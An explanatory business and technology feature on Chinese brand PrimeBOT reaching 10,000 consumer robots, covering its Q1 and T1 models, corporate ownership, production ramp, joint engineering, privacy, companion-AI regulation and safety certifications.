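# PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot and what it shows about consumer robot manufacturing in China

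## The announcement and the company behind it

PrimeBOT is a Chinese brand of small robots for private buyers. On 8 November 2026 the company behind it announced that its 10,000th robot had rolled off the production line, 49 days after its first two models, the Q1 and the T1, went on sale and 14 days after the 5,000th robot. A robot has "rolled off the line" when the factory has finished assembling it, whether or not anyone has bought it or taken it home. PrimeBOT calls its products personal robots, meaning robots that one person owns for play, learning and company, and sells them as an early consumer form of embodied AI.

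Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body. Unlike a chatbot, which takes in text and returns text, an embodied system has to turn input from its cameras, microphones and force sensors into movement, then respond to the effects of that movement on the room and the people in it.

PrimeBOT reached its 10,000th robot in Kunshan, Jiangsu province, where the electronics manufacturer Lens Technology assembles the robots. According to DoNews' *当机器人遇上中国制造*, a trade-press feature from the factory floor, the cumulative total on a large screen changed from 9,999 to 10,000 at 10:42 a.m. Liu Dongfang, PrimeBOT's co-president and the head of its Q business unit, applauded in front of the screen with Jiang Nan, Lens's president for China, and the business writer Wu Xiaobo.

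That Sunday, PrimeBOT sent the press a statement, and its owner, Swancor Advanced Materials (上纬新材), filed a notice with the Shanghai stock exchange. At 14:20 the financial news service Yicai (第一财经) ran a brief, *上纬新材第10000台启元机器人下线* (2026), which drew on the newspaper Securities Times and on remarks by Liu. At 16:01 Yicai summarised the exchange notice in *上纬新材：消费级具身智能机器人产品“启元Q1”和“启元T1”下线1万台* (2026).

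The notice is much drier than the statement. According to 黄 (2026), in *上纬新材，利好传来！年内股价大涨超40%* for National Business Daily, Swancor says that capacity is rising steadily, the yield is good, and 10,000 units of the two models combined have come off the line. Swancor also lists risks, including a slower production ramp-up, disappointed customers, orders that fail to materialise and trouble with core parts. It adds that robots bring in only a small share of its revenue and that it cannot yet predict their effect on its 2026 results.

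The notice is the better evidence of the two documents. Swancor's exchange notices open with a standard declaration in which the directors vouch for the contents and accept legal responsibility for them, so an invented total would expose them to liability. The wording appears, for instance, in 上纬新材's *股票交易异常波动公告* (2026), from late October. The total is still the company's own figure, and no auditor, regulator or market research firm appears to have published a separate count. The visitors in Kunshan saw a number on a screen in the factory. Checking the total would require production records from more than one place, because PrimeBOT, as DoNews reports, uses several production bases, including Lens's.

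The state-owned newspaper Global Times reported the news under a headline about accelerating large-scale manufacturing of consumer embodied AI. Zhang (2026), in *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, drew on PrimeBOT's statement and on comments from unnamed analysts and "industry observers", who called the 10,000-unit level an inflection point for Chinese consumer robotics. The only named outside expert, Wang Peng, an associate researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the paper that the technology is beginning to move beyond the laboratory into households, shops and schools. His comment is about the sector and does not verify PrimeBOT's count. Zhang also reports that the robot maker AgiBot has become the world's largest supplier of humanoid robots by shipments, but does not mention Swancor or say that AgiBot's side controls PrimeBOT's owner.

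A week later, the state news agency Xinhua published a short video, *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026). The caption calls the 10,000th personal robot the 10,000th "humanoid robot" and gives no source for its output figures, which match PrimeBOT's own.

The change of noun matters because people who count humanoids disagree about whether small or wheeled machines qualify. A humanoid robot has roughly the layout of a human body, with a head, arms and a torso. The Q1 has two legs and fits the term apart from its size. The T1 switches between a humanoid shape on wheeled legs and a four-legged one. In its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), Swancor (上纬新材) calls the Q1 a humanoid and the T1 a transformable robot. The exchange notice gives one total for both models, so the number of humanoids among the 10,000 depends on the mix of models and on how one classes the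 T1.

Engineers compare such bodies by their degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, which usually means one powered joint. A knee that only bends and straightens has one, while a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and rotates needs three. Each additional degree of freedom expands what the robot can do and gives the factory another motor to fit, wire and test.

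### PrimeBOT, Qiyuan, Swancor and AgiBot

Chinese and English reports use different names for the same things, which can make it seem that more companies are involved than there are. PrimeBOT is the English name of the brand that Chinese reports call 启元, or Qiyuan. A design award confirms the match. PrimeBOT (2026) announced in July that its Q1 had won gold at the A' Design Award, an international design competition, and Swancor, in 上纬新材's half-year report, credits the same gold to the "启元 Q1".

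Swancor owns the brand and has two wholly owned subsidiaries with Qiyuan in their names, one in Shanghai and one in Beijing. Some English summaries transliterate Swancor's name as "Shangwei New Material". AgiBot is a different company, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots whose Chinese name is 智元 (Zhiyuan), which differs from Qiyuan by one Chinese character.

*Chinese firm unveils world’s smallest humanoid robot* (Ngo, 2026) describes PrimeBOT as a subsidiary of AgiBot, which is wrong about the corporate structure but nearly right about who is in charge.

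### How a resin maker came to sell robots

Swancor makes corrosion-resistant resins for facilities such as chemical plants and power stations, and epoxy resins for wind turbine blades. These two lines brought in 84 percent of its 2025 revenue of about 1.8 billion yuan. The figures come from the company's May 2026 reply to the Shanghai exchange's questions about its annual report, 上纬新材's *关于2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026). The reply is also the clearest account of how control of the company changed hands.

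The former owners signed an agreement on 8 July 2025 to transfer shares to Shanghai Zhiyuan Hengyue, a partnership linked to AgiBot. Under the agreement, the new owner nominated all nine directors, and the directors and managers it had chosen then proposed the senior executives. The new board and management took over on 25 November 2025.

The partnership holds 58.62 percent of Swancor, according to 吕 (2026) in *上纬新材前三季度亏损4.22亿元，机器人业务尚未确认收入*, a report for the financial site Wallstreetcn. The stake is often called AgiBot's as shorthand, but AgiBot itself is one of Swancor's indirect shareholders. In its October notice, Swancor (上纬新材) names Deng Taihua as its "actual controller", the Chinese regulatory term for whoever ultimately controls a listed company.

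The resin business carried on much as before. Its old managers stayed, and the sellers guaranteed its profits for three years. They promised at least 80 million yuan of net profit before one-off items for 2025, but the business made about 43 million, so they paid Swancor the difference of nearly 37 million.

In September 2025 the buyer declared that it had no clear plan to change Swancor's main business, or to make major adjustments to it, within the next 12 months, but Swancor presented its first robot on 31 December. The company repeats in its filings that robots are an addition and resin is still the core. That is plainly true of revenue, but robots took about nine-tenths of the research budget in the first half of 2026.

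Tian Hua, Swancor's chief executive, gave several reasons for making robots in an interview published in English (Cheng, *Through Qiyuan, Swancor wants to make personal robots widely affordable*). Tian wanted to improve life through embodied intelligence, and also cited a product category that nobody had yet defined, government support, and Swancor's experience with light, strong materials that could go into robot bodies. Only the last reason has anything to do with resin, and it looks weak so far, since the materials have only reached development trials in parts such as robot feet and connecting rods, according to Swancor's half-year report. The company's change of owner explains the move into robots much better.

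AgiBot's side contributed people and some software. Tian had been AgiBot's general manager of ecosystem development and its chief supply officer, and before that held senior posts at Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group. AgiBot also licensed 14 items of software to Swancor for 26 million yuan. They consisted of embedded code and communication middleware, which passes messages between a robot's components. Swancor told the exchange that the licence saved more than three months of development. It also distinguished this general-purpose code from the software for motion control and decision-making, which it regards as the core of a competitive product.

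The line has a regulatory purpose. AgiBot also makes robots, and Swancor has undertaken to stay independent and to avoid competition with its controlling side that would seriously harm Swancor. It is hard to judge from outside how separate the two companies are in daily practice, and the chairman's case shows why.

Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot, chairs Swancor's board. Peng presided over the meeting of 29 April 2026 at which the board approved the development plan for the robot business, according to 上纬新材's *第四届董事会第五次会议决议公告* (2026). On the day of the 10,000th robot, Peng also did much of the explaining about why the Q1 is so small, how the company set its price, and why a household robot should be fun before it is useful. Yet Swancor had stated in a notice of 26 May, which Coinlive summarised in English, that Peng holds no senior management or administrative post and takes no part in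 specific research and development.

Both can be true, because a chairman can set a product's direction and talk about it fluently without designing any of it, and Peng did not claim in Kunshan to have done the engineering. The disclaimer is probably meant to support the separation between AgiBot and Swancor, since it would be harder to believe that their development teams are independent if an AgiBot co-founder designed Swancor's robots. Still, the product's public face is, on paper, not involved in its development.

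Tian handles day-to-day management with Zhao Gang, whom Swancor appointed president and chief operating officer on 29 October, ten days before the announcement. Zhao had worked at Huawei, the phone maker Honor and the electric car maker Leapmotor.

### From the brand launch to the 10,000th robot

Swancor launched the brand with a video of the Q1 on 31 December 2025, five weeks after the new board took office. In January 2026 it showed the robot at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. Ngo, citing the website Interesting Engineering, reports that the T1 was there too, but Swancor says the T1 debuted at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July. Swancor's date is the safer one for the formal launch, though it does not rule out an earlier preview.

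As late as May, Swancor told the exchange that it had no clear plan yet for large-scale production or sales. Companies word such replies cautiously to avoid making promises to investors that they may not keep, so this one may understate how far preparations had gone, but the visible steps towards a factory all came later. In July, Swancor signed a contract with a Lens subsidiary for a production line on the scale of 10,000 robots. Lens moved into the Kunshan site in late August, and the first robot came off the line there in late September.

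Sales of both models opened on 20 September, and PrimeBOT delivered its first robots on 1 October in seven cities, including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. These may well be the seven cities where Swancor listed showrooms in its half-year report, in which case the other four are Guangzhou, Wuhan, Xi'an and Xiamen. PrimeBOT announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October, in a Cailian Press report carried by 东方财富网 as *启元机器人第5000台个人机器人正式下线* (2026). The 10,000th followed a fortnight later.

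The 49 days in the headlines are counted from the opening of sales. The company has not said when it built the first of the 10,000 robots, so the figure does not show how long the factories took to make them.

Before sales opened, Tian, the chief executive, argued in remarks to the Chinese technology news site 36Kr that consumer robots would become a real business only once a company could "truly deliver 10,000 identical standardized units". Tian did not yet reveal the Q1's price in the remarks, which Cheng presented in English. By 8 November PrimeBOT had, by its own count, assembled 10,000 robots, and it had been making deliveries for a little over five weeks.

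## What a personal robot is: the Q1 and the T1

PrimeBOT defines a personal robot by its role in its owner's life. In the interview that Cheng presented in English, Tian Hua, Swancor's chief executive, says that industrial robots are tools for production and home robots are tools for completing tasks, while a personal robot accompanies one person through "growth, learning, and life". The definition does not require legs or a minimum size, strength or intelligence.

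Tian gives the robot vacuum as an example of a product that is not a personal robot. It cleans the floor, which is useful, but it does not understand its owner and so has no emotional value.

A programmable toy is harder to exclude from the definition of a personal robot. iCreateRobot's *Specifications* describes one that weighs 425 grams and has a camera, a microphone, a small gripper and voice dialogue. A child can talk to it and learn to program it, and PrimeBOT offers the Q1 to children for much the same purposes. The toy could be excluded only because it accompanies too little of the child's life, and Tian doesn't say how much is enough.

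The wording would also cover a smart speaker with legs. Tian complains that makers of existing companion robots take a language model built for text chat on a phone and put it in a new casing. This complaint suggests a stricter test, that the body has to contribute something. A speaker that only walked around while answering the usual questions would fail. PrimeBOT has demonstrated that its robot's body can contribute when a relative calls, by going to another room to fetch the person being called.

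The American company 1X sells its humanoid NEO for $20,000 to do chores such as unloading the dishwasher and watering plants, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). NEO is a home robot in Tian's scheme, but it also answers questions through a built-in language model and would live with its owner, as a Q1 does. PrimeBOT is also moving towards chores. *PrimeBOT debuts world's first transformable personal humanoid robot* (Electronics360, 2026) lists collecting deliveries and carrying small items among the T1's uses, and Tian expects personal robots to become "little housekeepers" in time.

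So the boundary depends mostly on what the seller promises. That makes "personal robot" adequate for branding but a poor statistical category. It also makes it easy for the company that defined the term to claim the "first personal robot".

### Why housework is excluded

The definition most clearly excludes housework. Tian calls housework "a world-class problem" and says the company is exploring it but will not bring it to market soon. PrimeBOT still plans a household model called PrimeMind, and at the launch in September it showed an in-house humanoid, the H1, washing, folding and hanging clothes. Staff said the routine took about 30 minutes, according to 智东西's *10岁小孩姐，都能轻松给机器人编程！稚晖君连发两款万元级机器人* (2026).

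The caution seems justified. At the World Humanoid Robot Games' first household contest, in August 2026, some robots scratched wardrobes and washing machines or pulled off door handles, according to 师天浩观察's *机器人进家门？价格不能超过冰箱* (2026). NEO's delivery date has slipped from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously. For difficult chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset operates the robot and sees through its cameras.

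The Q1 could not do much housework even with better software. It has 22 degrees of freedom in its whole body, while iFixit lists 75 for NEO, 44 of them in the hands. The Q1's hands cannot do fine work, and a technician at the launch told Leiphone that a more capable hand was still in development (邓, 2026, *启仔远仔，想成为第一个被你带回家的硅基伙伴*). The robot is also only about as tall as a kitchen worktop.

### The two bodies

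| | Q1 | T1 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Two-legged humanoid that folds up for carrying | Wheeled humanoid that turns into a four-legged robot |
| Height | 88 cm | About 1 m upright |
| Weight | 15 kg | 16 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 22 | 16, in an unverified listing |
| What the dearer version adds | Development kits and hardware ports (Explorer) | Nvidia computer, all-round obstacle avoidance, self-charging, voice summons, load-following, developer interfaces (Pro) |

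These figures vary in quality. Tian gave the Q1's height and weight in the interview. The information about the versions comes from PrimeBOT's launch statement, which the business site Caijing (财经网) published as *启元机器人新品发布会召开* (2026). That statement gives neither height nor weight. The T1's weight of 16 kg comes from *把价格干到旗舰机水平，启元机器人正式开售能否破局* (2026), on the trade site RFID世界网.

Outside directories are less reliable still. Humanoid.Guide's *PrimeBOT T1*, the source of the 16 degrees of freedom, gives a height of 60 cm and a weight of 8.5 kg. It also lists six degrees of freedom in the hands but no fingers. The site marks the entry "Not Verified". The T1 might be 60 cm tall on four legs, but changing shape would not halve its weight. Humanoid.Guide's *PrimeBOT Q1* says the company has not confirmed that model's weight, although Tian has.

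PrimeBOT says it chose a height of 88 cm after visiting dozens of families, so that the robot would be at a small child's eye level. The robot folds into a 22-inch suitcase, and Tian says developers can carry one this size in a bag. Tian adds that a small robot is less likely to unsettle people by seeming almost human.

The T1 has two forms, which use the same joints, structure and power system. Indoors it stands on wheeled legs, turns on the spot and, according to the company, runs at less than 43 decibels. Outdoors it drops onto four legs, and its camera retracts as it changes shape. In this form it can cross obstacles 15 cm high, climb 30-degree slopes and follow its owner while carrying a 3 kg load.

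Some of the most attractive abilities in the launch coverage are missing from the basic T1. The launch statement lists all-round obstacle avoidance, self-charging and following while carrying a load as additions in the Pro version. A family buying the cheaper robot for its nine sensors should check what the software does with them.

### Are they humanoids?

The Q1's size is a weak reason not to call it a humanoid. RoboCup's *K1 Product Specifications* (2026) describes a robot for the humanoid league of RoboCup, an international robot football competition. The K1 is 95 cm tall, weighs about 19.5 kg and has 22 degrees of freedom: six in each leg, four in each arm and two in the head. The Q1 also has 22, which may well be divided the same way. If engineers accept the K1 as a humanoid, they have little reason to exclude the Q1.

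The T1 is a humanoid only while it stands upright, and even then it would be left out of a count limited to robots that walk on two legs. PrimeBOT does not always use the half-year report's term, "transformable robot". When both models received an American safety certificate in November, the announcement called it a humanoid certificate.

### How the Q1 moves

According to DoNews, Swancor's chairman, Peng Zhihui, describes the robot as a "brain" that perceives and plans, a "cerebellum" that coordinates the whole body, and hardware that carries out the movement.

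If the owner asks the robot to come closer and wave, microphones and cameras pass the request and a view of the room to PrimeVista, the company's speech and vision model. PrimeVista interprets the request, and the planning software turns it into a series of actions. PrimeMotion, the movement model, then has to coordinate the legs and the arm, because raising an arm shifts the robot's weight and could tip it over. It sends commands to the joints and uses sensor readings to correct them as the robot moves. A third model, PrimeGo, handles perception and following, chiefly for a robot with two body shapes.

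PrimeBOT reports making 152 versions of the PrimeMotion model and testing on more than 1,200 robots, but these figures measure development effort rather than how often the robot falls over.

The joints are the most distinctive part of the hardware. Each weighs about 260 grams and is roughly the size of an egg. If all 22 degrees of freedom used the same unit, the joints would weigh about 5.7 kg in total, out of the robot's 15 kg. PrimeBOT calls them quasi-direct-drive joints, a term that refers to the gearing.

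An electric motor turns fast but with little force. A gearbox with ratio *N* reduces the output speed and multiplies the motor's torque, or turning force, by about *N*. Many robot arms use a ratio of around 100, so a small motor can lift a lot. But a high ratio also makes the arm harder for a person to push, because the push has to spin the motor through the gears, and the motor's inertia, or resistance to changes of speed, is effectively *N*² times as large at the joint. A ratio of 100 multiplies the inertia by 10,000, while a ratio of 8 multiplies it by only 64.

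A quasi-direct-drive joint combines a strong motor with a low gear ratio, usually below about 10, so it gives way when pushed. The launch statement does not give the Q1's ratio. In Kunshan, Liu Dongfang, who runs the Q business, moved a joint by hand and said a child could do it with one finger.

With low gearing, the motor has to supply more of the force itself, which takes more current and produces more heat. The Q1's small body keeps both low enough to make soft joints practical. The robot weighs half as much as NEO and is about half as tall, so a joint holding up the body in a similar pose needs roughly a quarter of the torque.

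Soft joints also make force control easier. A position-controlled joint moves to a set angle and pushes as hard as it can against anything in the way. A force-controlled joint regulates the push itself. A common rule is

τ = *K*(θ* − θ) − *D*ω

where τ is the torque, θ* the desired angle, θ the actual angle and ω the speed of the joint. *K* sets the stiffness, and *D* damps the movement. With a high *K* the leg can carry the robot's weight; with a low *K* the joint behaves like a weak spring. Liu describes the behaviour without giving a formula: the Q1 needs power to walk but must quickly go soft when it hits an obstacle. That depends on noticing the contact in time, so the softness is partly a property of the software.

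The robots perceive a room using only cameras, without sensors such as laser scanners that measure distance directly. Cameras are cheaper, but the software has to work out distances from images, and Peng's side accepts that this places heavier demands on the algorithms. Glass doors and dark staircases are difficult for such a system, and PrimeBOT has published no results for either.

### Programming, apps and the November update

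PrimeBOT offers three ways to program the robots. Developers can control the movement and torque of individual joints, and the company says they can also call more than 100 basic functions. Children can drag blocks together in a phone app, as a ten-year-old did on stage at the launch. Other users can describe what they want in ordinary language, and an AI agent drafts the program and checks it for errors.

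Tian told 36Kr before the launch that the software and hardware development kits were "fully open source and open access". At the launch, the company listed them as features of the more expensive Explorer version of the Q1. The standard version still includes block programming.

Low-level access may also be unsafe, and the launch material does not settle the question. According to 邓, Explorer owners can control the electric current in the joints. They could presumably write a program that makes the robot stiff and fast, unless the joints' own electronics enforce a limit.

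PrimeBOT plans to offer services including Ximalaya (audio stories), QQ Music, Youdao (English lessons), JD Health and the travel agency Ctrip through its app store, PrimeStore. Developers make and share skills on PrimeHub. On PrimeFLOW, users design new shells from a text description or a picture and 3D-print them. PrimeBOT says more than 1,000 developers have joined.

The comparison with smartphones is imperfect because, as 邓 points out, distributing a phone app to another user costs almost nothing, while a robot skill involves physical movement and costs more to develop and adapt. 爱范儿's *19999 元起，启元机器人想把「个人机器人」先卖进普通人的生活* (2026) adds that developers want many users before they invest, and users want skills before they buy.

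The first large software update came on 6 November, two days before the 10,000th robot, and changed more than 50 functions across the two models. DoNews' *启元机器人完成首次OTA升级，Q1/T1功能全面拓展* (2026), an AI-written news brief, lists the main changes. The Q1 gained six characters to switch between, task reminders and the ability to wake when its head is stroked. The T1 gained stair recognition, automatic switching between its forms on the way up or down, remote video calls and voice-triggered filming. Both received PrimeFLOW and spoken English practice.

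PrimeBOT had already presented PrimeFLOW, English practice and the T1's remote calls in September. If the brief is right to list them as additions, the robots that the first customers received in October either lacked some of the functions shown at the launch or had early versions of them. Consumer electronics companies often do this, but it makes a launch demonstration poor evidence of what the first customers received.

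### Protecting people before the robot

Tian divides safety into four layers: physical, electrical, data and relational. The physical layer is the most developed. Liu sums up the design rule as protecting people before the robot.

A two-legged robot that starts to fall can swing its arms and legs to regain its balance, and may hit somebody. The Q1 does not thrash much after a fall. When somebody picks it up, its joints stop applying force so that its legs do not kick. Soft silicone and covered gaps at the joints reduce the risk of trapped fingers, and screws and cables sit inside the body. The T1 lies down on four legs when its battery drops below 5 percent, because it would fall if it suddenly lost power while upright.

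All of these descriptions come from the company or from reporters at its events, and none includes a measured force. The Q1's small size is the most convincing protection because it does not depend on software. The energy released when a standing robot topples is proportional to its weight times its height, so the Q1 releases about a quarter as much as NEO. Still, it weighs about as much as a three-year-old, and going limp does not make it fall any less heavily on a toddler.

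Tian compares the electrical safety problem to that of people bringing electric bicycles indoors, where the worry is the battery. The relational layer is the principle that the robot may offer company and understanding, but people must make their own decisions.

### Cameras in the home

Tian promises that the robot will process and mask sensitive data locally, that the company will also mask data in the cloud and restrict access to it, and that users can turn the cameras on or off.

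The robots' functions make these promises harder to keep than they sound. The Q1 can store birthdays and preferences. At the launch, visitors could shake hands with a robot for about a minute to have their heart rate and blood oxygen measured. The T1 can follow a child around and record video, and parents can steer it remotely to talk to the child. Images have to leave the home during a remote call, so local processing alone cannot protect them. Switching off the cameras also leaves a robot that relies only on them unable to sense most of what is in the room.

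PrimeBOT also has a reason to want the data. Peng says the collection of data on physical behaviour has barely begun and that robots need real surroundings to learn from. DoNews gives this as one reason for taking them into homes. Tian's promises in the interview do not cover whether the company will train its models on recordings from customers or how long it will keep them.

Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) in *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) that companies should by default collect only the data they need, show clearly when a camera or microphone is on, and ask separately for consent to use data for training. Zhang said they should generally not keep raw audio and video for long, and also called for a physical emergency stop and a mode for minors. Tian's promises match the advice on local processing and camera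 control but do not cover the rest.

Robot companies may find it hard to win people's trust. A Japanese survey of 4,890 people by Chiba University, cited by 师天浩观察, found that 80 percent were willing to give health data to medical institutions, but only 40 to 50 percent to robot companies.

### The rules for companion AI

China's main new rules, the interim measures on human-like AI interaction services, came into force on 15 July 2026, two months before the robots went on sale. The Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April. According to City-Yuwa Partners' Japanese translation (2026), Article 2 applies the measures to AI services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion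 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that services without such continuing interaction, such as automated customer service, are not covered.

The test concerns the relationship, whether or not the AI has a body. The Q1 has an adjustable personality, voice and tone, it remembers its owner, and Peng compares living with it to raising a pet. PrimeBOT's long-term aim is for the robot to form an emotional bond with the family. The measures therefore very probably apply to the Q1's conversation functions, and the lawyers in Legal Daily discuss companion robots on that basis. The measures would probably not cover a T1 that only filmed or carried shopping.

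Article 8 bans seven kinds of activity, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026). Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. They also may not flatter users excessively, draw them into emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or generate content that encourages self-harm. For minors, the ban extends to content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, according to *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026).

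The measures affect which characters a Q1 can play. A pirate captain for a seven-year-old is probably fine, but an older sister could breach the ban on virtual relatives. Tian's business plan could also conflict with the measures. In the interview, Tian calls the second stage of the market "content dependency" and says the company wants to capture it. The phrase seems to mean a steady supply of stories and games that keeps people using the robot, which is legal. But the measures forbid providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal, so a company that measures success by daily use will have to be careful not to pursue either.

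A company must complete a safety assessment for the provincial cyberspace authority when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or meets certain other conditions. PrimeBOT has built 10,000 robots, so it is probably far below both thresholds, and the state may never have examined the robots' conversation functions under this procedure.

It is also unclear who the provider is. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for defining the regulated party poorly, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. One developer has already connected his own AI character, Taibai, to the Q1. If Taibai said something harmful to a child, the developer, the supplier of the language model and PrimeBOT could each blame one of the others.

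界面's *给AI玩具拟人化互动划红线，业内期待在实践中强化可行性* (2026) found in July that most AI toys for minors did not yet meet the measures. PrimeBOT's robots were not on sale at the time, so the finding does not directly cover them.

### Standards and certificates

Rules on physical safety are less developed. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 et al., 2026) lists two other measures from the spring: procedures for the ethical review of AI, in force since 2 April, and the industry ministry's 2026 standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. A standards system is a framework for the standards an industry needs, and it does not certify products or limit how hard a robot may hit a child.

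When the Q1 and T1 went on sale, China still had no unified standard for home robots, 邓 reports, so PrimeBOT put together its own. It took quality management from the car industry, testing from consumer electronics, and home safety from existing compulsory certification requirements. The car standard, IATF 16949, governs how a factory controls its processes. It helps keep the robots consistent from one unit to the next, but doesn't address whether they are safe around small children.

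北京商报's *启元Q1、T1获中美欧三项机器人认证* (2026) reported on 24 November that both models had obtained the Chinese CR certificate, the European CE certification and certification to the North American standard UL 3300. The report came nearly eight weeks after the first deliveries and 16 days after the 10,000th robot. PrimeBOT may have had results earlier, but its first customers bought their robots before it had announced any of the three certifications.

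The CR scheme is voluntary and generally covers electrical, mechanical and functional safety and cybersecurity. In *国产机器人拿到全球 “安全通行证”，可直接落地欧美工厂*, 胡 (2026) puts this in everyday terms as whether the robot leaks current, traps hands, runs out of control or lets hackers in. AgiBot's A2 already held the first CR certificate for a humanoid, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元远征A3斩获全球权威认证，中国人形机器人整机安全再上新台阶* (2026), so AgiBot knew the process.

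CE conformity is required for sale in the European Union, but for many products the manufacturer can declare it without an outside laboratory. Here the German testing company TÜV Rheinland examined mechanical safety, functional safety, cybersecurity and the protection of private data. UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, so it suits the Q1 and T1 better than an industrial standard would. According to 北京商报, PrimeBOT says its certificate is the first under UL 3300 for a humanoid.

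The longest account of the certification, 紫牛新闻's *接轨国际规范，启元 Q1、启元T1 获全球首张 UL3300 人形机器人认证* (2026), reads like a company release. But the certificates are probably genuine, because the account names senior people from all three certifying bodies at the ceremony, and those bodies could disown false ones. The certificates are the best outside evidence that the two designs meet recognised safety requirements. The account gives no contact forces, fall results or test conditions, and does not mention any trial with children.

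## How production rose from 10 to 240 robots a day

A safety certificate covers a design, which the factory then has to reproduce thousands of times. PrimeBOT says the main difficulty in making consumer robots is keeping quality consistent across large batches, according to 金融界's *上纬新材两款消费级具身智能机器人累计下线1万台* (2026), an AI-written market brief.

Every new factory goes through a production ramp, the period in which it raises its output to the planned rate. PrimeBOT says that its contract factory for whole robots began mass production in October and went from 10 robots a day to 240 in 37 days. DoNews has the fullest set of the company's figures:

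| PrimeBOT's figure | Before | After | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole robots a day | 10 | 240 | 37 days |
| Joints a day | 400 | 4,000 | 10 days |
| First-pass yield of joints | 81% | 97% | No separate figure |
| First-pass yield of whole robots | No figure | 89% | No figure |

First-pass yield is the share of units that pass inspection without rework. A technician may be able to fix a robot that fails by replacing a part or tightening a screw, then test it again.

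Gao Quanzhong, a co-president of PrimeBOT and head of its central research department, also gave a takt time, the interval between one finished robot and the next on a line. He put it at 2.5 minutes in the company's press text on the 5,000th robot. Each robot takes far longer than that to build. If each one spent three hours on the line, for example, the line would have to hold 72 robots at once to finish one every 2.5 minutes.

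Daily output depends on working hours as well as takt time, the interval between finished robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports a 10-minute interval at the robot maker UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou and a planned capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days.

The daily figures in the table are also capacities (产能 in Chinese), meaning the number of robots a plant could make in a day with its staff, machines and parts in place. Actual output can be lower.

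### A Q1 on its way through the plant

Liu Dongfang told visitors in Kunshan that a Q1 has more than 300 parts. This is a coarse count that presumably treats some assemblies as single parts. PrimeBOT and its suppliers set up a storage area with racks for the materials, and driverless carts carry the materials from station to station.

At the joint station, workers build the small motor units that move the robot. PrimeBOT runs the wiring through the inside of each joint, where it cannot catch on furniture. Liu compared robots with outside cables to someone walking around attached to an IV drip. Jiang Nan of Lens said internal wiring also makes the robot more durable. But it presumably makes assembly harder, because the worker has less room and a damaged cable is difficult to reach.

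On the day of the 10,000th robot, workers were assembling hips while rows of arms and legs went through ageing tests nearby. An ageing test runs a module for about half an hour to reveal loose fittings and irregular movement, not to imitate years of use. With a robot finished every 2.5 minutes, the plant must be testing modules for 12 robots at any moment, or 60 modules if each robot has two arms, two legs and a hip unit.

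The plant tests the head in a soundproof box that looks like a two-compartment refrigerator, checking whether the microphones pick up speech, how the speaker sounds and how much background noise the head makes. A noisy fan or a badly seated microphone would matter more in a Q1 than in a warehouse robot, because owners mostly use the Q1 by talking to it.

After final assembly, each robot walks on a treadmill, and DoNews saw dozens doing so at once. If 30 of them were ordinary production units and one finished every 2.5 minutes, each would have walked for about 75 minutes. PrimeBOT has not published the actual duration, and some of the treadmills may have been running as a demonstration for the visitors.

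Testing the modules before they go into a robot saves work. If a loose gear turns up in an arm on the bench, workers can fix it without having to open a finished robot, replace the arm and repeat the final tests.

Small errors also add up along a limb. In People's Daily's *带着上下游，人形机器人加速跑起来* (2026), Li Deping, who heads the AI teaching office at Jinan University, said that slight differences, such as in the tightness of a screw, grow across a humanoid's linked joints until they visibly disturb its walking or grasping. Li was speaking about the industry in general. As a rough example, if the hip joint of a 40 cm leg is off by half a degree, the foot lands about 3.5 mm from the position the software calculates, not counting errors at the knee and ankle. PrimeBOT's plant therefore measures such offsets during calibration so that the software can correct for them.

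PrimeBOT keeps the test results for the life of each robot. If a Q1 breaks down in a customer's home, Liu says, technicians can look up its factory results to narrow down the cause. The records could be even more useful if a batch of joints turned out to be faulty, because the company could find every robot that contained one, as long as its system links each part to a particular robot. PrimeBOT says its manufacturing software makes the whole process traceable, which suggests that the system does record those links.

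### Who does what

PrimeBOT defines the product and designs the core technology. Lens turns the design into manufacturing steps that workers and machines can repeat. To do this, it develops equipment, builds automated lines and sets up the final inspection. Lens can also suggest design changes, and the two companies worked together from the trial stage.

Wu Xiaobo asked in Kunshan which of the two companies sets the quality standard. Liu answered that both take part, but that in consumer products the company closer to the consumer has more say. They settle disagreements by what the consumer needs, which presumably means that PrimeBOT prevails.

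Sources give two dates for their agreement. DoNews dates the contract for the 10,000-robot line to July 2026 and says the line would cover precision parts, joint modules and final assembly. 时代财经's *机器人收入还没入账，上纬新材市值已逼近千亿* (2026) gives 13 October as the date of the agreement, for the first phase of a line on the same scale.

The project was under way before the October agreement, because Lens had already finished its first robot in Kunshan by then. Most likely the July contract set out the plan and the October one settled its first phase. The companies may instead have made an existing agreement public on 13 October. Neither company seems to have explained the difference.

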